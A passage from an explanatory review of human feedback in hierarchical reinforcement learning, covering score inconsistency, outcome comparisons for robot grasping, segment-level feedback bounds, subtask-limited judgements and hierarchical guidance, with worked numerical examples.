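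Numerical scores can also be inconsistent. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examines real-time scores from 50 people who watched agents play three games. For each game, the researchers picked eight stretches of play and found the most similar stretch at least 100 steps away from each. Nearly identical behaviour often received very different scores. Some of the difference may come from people changing their standards, since a move that looks promising early on can look poor once the agent has improved. A comparison avoids that problem because the person judges both options at the same time.

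### Judging what actually happened

Pinsler and colleagues ask people to judge what the agent achieved, rather than a picture of the subgoal it was supposed to achieve. In their main test, a simulated robot hand picks up objects. The upper level chooses where to hold the object and which of three grasp types to use (pinch, power or medium wrap). The lower-level policy for that grasp type then chooses ten numbers that set the hand's positions and orientation.

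People can easily see whether an object slipped or twisted, but few could say which of two lists of ten numbers is better. The system therefore measures each result by how far the object moved sideways, how far it moved vertically and how much it turned. A reward model learns from comparisons of these results.

However, the robot has to choose a grasp before it can see the result. A second model therefore learns to predict the outcome score from the object and the planned motion. Every attempt gives this model a training example, even when nobody has judged the result, because the first model can score it.

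The upper level then favours the option with the highest value of

expected reward + c · standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures the second model's uncertainty and c is a constant. Suppose a pinch grasp has an expected reward of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and a power grasp has 0.5 and 0.4. With c = 1, the totals are 0.7 and 0.9, so the robot tries the power grasp and learns more about it. For grasping, the upper level also takes into account how well the object's shape matches parts of objects it has held successfully before.

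Pinsler and colleagues first tested the method on a simpler task, in which a simulated arm throws a ball at a target from the left or the right. After 500 throws, the arm chose the correct side 97% of the time. When it learned directly from comparisons of motions, without the outcome model, it chose correctly 75% of the time.

The system requests a comparison only when the predicted effect of the answer on the outcome model exceeds a threshold. Over 200 throws, it requested about 60 comparisons with a low threshold and about 10 with a high one. With the high threshold, the robot still learned to choose the correct side, but its throws were less precise.

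On the grasping task, the success rate rose from 58% to 89% after 250 attempts, averaged over three runs. Nearly all of this gain came from better motions. The upper level chose grasp types well from the start because of the shape matching. Its choices got worse while the reward models were learning, then returned to about their original level. So feedback on outcomes can improve the lower level, which receives no human feedback in HhP or MENTOR.

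A script, not a person, supplied these preferences. It compared attempts using a hidden reward with random noise added, and the robot received no environment reward. The results show that a robot can make good use of outcome comparisons, but they don't show whether people make those comparisons reliably. Pinsler and colleagues call for larger tests with human teachers, whose errors may not resemble the added noise.

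As with DIPPER's labels, a failed trip to the key can count against choosing the key, even if only the movements caused the failure.

### How much behaviour to judge at once

The longer the piece of behaviour, the less a simple verdict reveals about it. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, study this for agents without a hierarchy. They divide an episode of H steps into m equal segments, and the agent receives a thumbs up or thumbs down at the end of each. They measure learning by regret, which is the return the agent loses during training because it does not yet have the best policy:

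regret after K episodes = sum over episodes of (best possible return − return of the policy used).

Their bound on regret contains the factor exp(H · r / 2m), where H is the number of steps in an episode, r is the largest possible reward per step and m is the number of segments judged separately. With H = 20 and r = 1, the factor is about 22,000 for one verdict on the whole episode, 148 for two segments and 12 for four. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth of this kind.

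Splitting an episode into shorter segments can make verdicts more informative, because a long segment can be so good or so bad that its verdict is nearly certain. In their model, an episode worth 8 gets a thumbs up 99.97% of the time and one worth 6 gets it 99.75% of the time, so the verdicts hardly distinguish them. If each episode is split evenly into four segments, the segments are worth 2 and 1.5, and they get a thumbs up 88% and 82% of the time. If people instead reported the total reward of each segment, more segments would barely help, because the total for a whole episode already shows which episode was better.

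This is an argument for asking people about subtasks when they give simple verdicts, but it does not cover comparisons between two pieces of behaviour. Subtasks also vary in length, whereas the segments in this model are equal. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends the theory to segments whose number and boundaries the algorithm can choose.

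Gao and colleagues argue that labels for whole attempts do not show which part mattered, while labels for single steps are noisy and miss the value of actions that only work together, such as opening a fridge and taking out an apple. They train their language-model agents on preferences at three levels at once, comparing whole attempts, groups of actions and single steps. Their labels come from expert records and repeated trials, so the noise they describe is in the estimates, not in human judgement.

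### When nobody can judge the whole attempt

Yan and Lipton study what an agent can learn if people can judge only short sequences of its behavior. In their model, an episode has a fixed number of high-level decisions, each followed by a fixed number of actions. People give reliable feedback only on sequences no longer than the larger of these two numbers. With 20 decisions of ten actions each, a person could judge the list of 20 subgoals or the ten actions that serve one of them, but not all 200 actions. Their own example is a long essay, where a reader judges the outline or a single argument.

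If people can give numerical scores, they need to score only the low-level actions, not the plan as a whole. The low-level policy receives these scores plus a large bonus for finishing at its subgoal. The bonus must be at least twice the highest possible score for a whole episode, so that the policy cannot gain by collecting high scores and finishing in the wrong place. The sum of the scores for a subtask measures how good the controller's choice of that subtask was. The controller tries the subtasks with the highest optimistic estimates.

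Yan and Lipton prove that this method's regret is sublinear, meaning it grows more slowly than the number of episodes. With a standard algorithm at the lower level, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. If total regret is 10 after 100 episodes, it is about 100 after 10,000, so the average regret per episode falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

The proof assumes that some low-level policy can reach every subgoal with certainty. This excludes the locked-door case, where "go to the goal" is impossible from the start. Regret is measured against the best agent that uses the given subgoals, so a poor set of subgoals still limits the result. A score of 0.7 also has to mean the same thing in every subtask, and the inconsistent scores in *Pref-GUIDE* make that doubtful.

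People can compare attempts without a shared scale, but if they only compare attempts at the same subgoal, their choices can't show which subgoal is worth more. Suppose every attempt at the key is worth 1 and every attempt at the wall is worth 0, plus a little for neat movement. Both attempts in a comparison then have the same subgoal value, which cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula would therefore give the same probabilities if the wall were worth 1 and the key 0.

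People's answers therefore have the same probabilities in both worlds. A deterministic algorithm makes the same choice whenever it gets the same labels, and in one of the worlds that choice loses about 1 per episode. Ten million more labels of this kind would not help, because ranking whole plans requires comparisons across subtasks.

People may see no sensible way to make those comparisons, such as ranking a clip of walking to the key against a clip of opening the door. *STAIR* (2025) therefore favours comparisons between clips from the same stage of a task. These may be easier to judge, but an agent that received only such labels could face the problem Yan and Lipton describe.

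Comparisons within subtasks are sometimes enough. For their positive results on comparisons, Yan and Lipton assume that reward is a weighted sum of known features, that answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and that instructions can make people give enough weight to reaching the subgoal. If the number of broken vases is one of the features, comparing two routes to the key can reveal its weight, which applies to every other subtask. Comparisons within subtasks can't reveal the weights of features that vary only between subtasks.

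When high-level comparisons are necessary, the designer must also decide what people should assume about the lower level. People can judge a plan as the agent would carry it out now, or as it would go if the agent achieved every subgoal perfectly. Assuming perfect execution is easier, because people don't have to keep track of skills that change during training, but it gives biased information about the current agent.

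In Yan and Lipton's bounds, this bias makes low-level labels much less effective. Halving the part of the error that depends on these labels takes four times as many of them if people judge current performance, and 16 times as many if they imagine perfect execution. These rates are theoretical, and no experiment shows how well people would handle either question.

### Correcting the subgoal before the actions

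Asking for feedback at both levels need not double the work. *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) describes a procedure called hierarchical guidance, in which an expert names correct choices instead of comparing options. After each episode, the expert checks whether the agent completed the task and, if it did, answers no further questions about that episode.

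If the agent failed, the expert names the correct subgoal for each of the agent's decisions, then reviews those decisions in order. If the agent chose the right subgoal and reached it, the expert moves on to the next decision. If the agent chose the right subgoal but failed to reach it, the expert labels the correct actions for that subtask and stops. If the agent chose the wrong subgoal, the expert stops without labelling any actions.

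In the key-and-door task, an agent that heads straight for the locked door needs only the feedback that it should get the key. Correcting its steps towards the door would be wasted effort. If it chooses the key but gets stuck in a corner, its movements are worth correcting.

Suppose an episode has 20 decisions of ten actions each, and that naming a subgoal, checking a result and naming an action each take one unit of effort. After a failure, the expert spends at most 50 units, with 20 on subgoals, 20 on checks and 10 on actions. Labelling every action would take 200. Le and colleagues prove a bound on total labelling effort that has this ratio, leaving aside the check at the end of every episode.

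They tested the procedure in simulated mazes of 16 rooms, where the subgoals were to go through a particular door or reach the target. The agent approached 100% success in fewer than 1,000 episodes and needed only a fraction of the action labels a single-level learner used. Most of its requests for action labels came early, and once it could move between rooms, it mainly needed help choosing where to go.

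Le and colleagues also tried a version in which the expert corrected only subgoals and the agent learned actions by reinforcement learning. They rewarded the low-level policies for reaching their subgoals and kept experience only from the part of an episode where the agent's subgoals matched the expert's. This version needed more subgoal labels in the maze because the low-level policies learned slowly, so episodes kept failing and the expert had to keep stepping in.

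The guided agent did much better than an unguided hierarchical agent in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The unguided agent mostly failed to learn to fetch the key, even when its list contained only that subgoal and the one before it. The expert had to give the correct sequence of four subgoals only once, and a program could then do the labelling. The result is good evidence that correct subgoals help, but the experiment did not test how often people get them right.

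### What subgoal preferences leave out

In HhP and MENTOR, people compare only subgoals. Low-level labels cannot replace these comparisons across subtasks. The agent then learns its movements from a reward for reaching the subgoal, which is enough if it doesn't matter how the agent gets there. If the agent must avoid a vase on its way to a key, people would also have to compare routes to the key, or the designer would have to write a penalty.

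Subgoal preferences may not rank whole plans either. HhP's annotators compare two subgoals from the same state, so their labels don't determine how scores in one state should relate to scores in another. For example, adding 0.1 to every score in one state would change none of the predicted answers, but it would change the total bonus for a plan that passes through that state. HhP's environment return can correct some of the resulting errors. MENTOR avoids this gap, but only by asking people to compare decisions made in different states.

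People who see only a subgoal may not know whether the agent can reach it. A design that relies on their answers therefore also needs other information about what the agent can do, such as MENTOR's distance limit or a record of which subgoals the agent has recently reached.

A practical compromise would be to ask people about subgoals first, and about movements only when the agent keeps failing at a subgoal they prefer. Environment reward could replace the first check in hierarchical guidance, so people would review only episodes where the agent missed the goal. This would save effort in the plain key-and-door task, but if there is a vase on the short route, people would also have to check some successful episodes for a broken vase.
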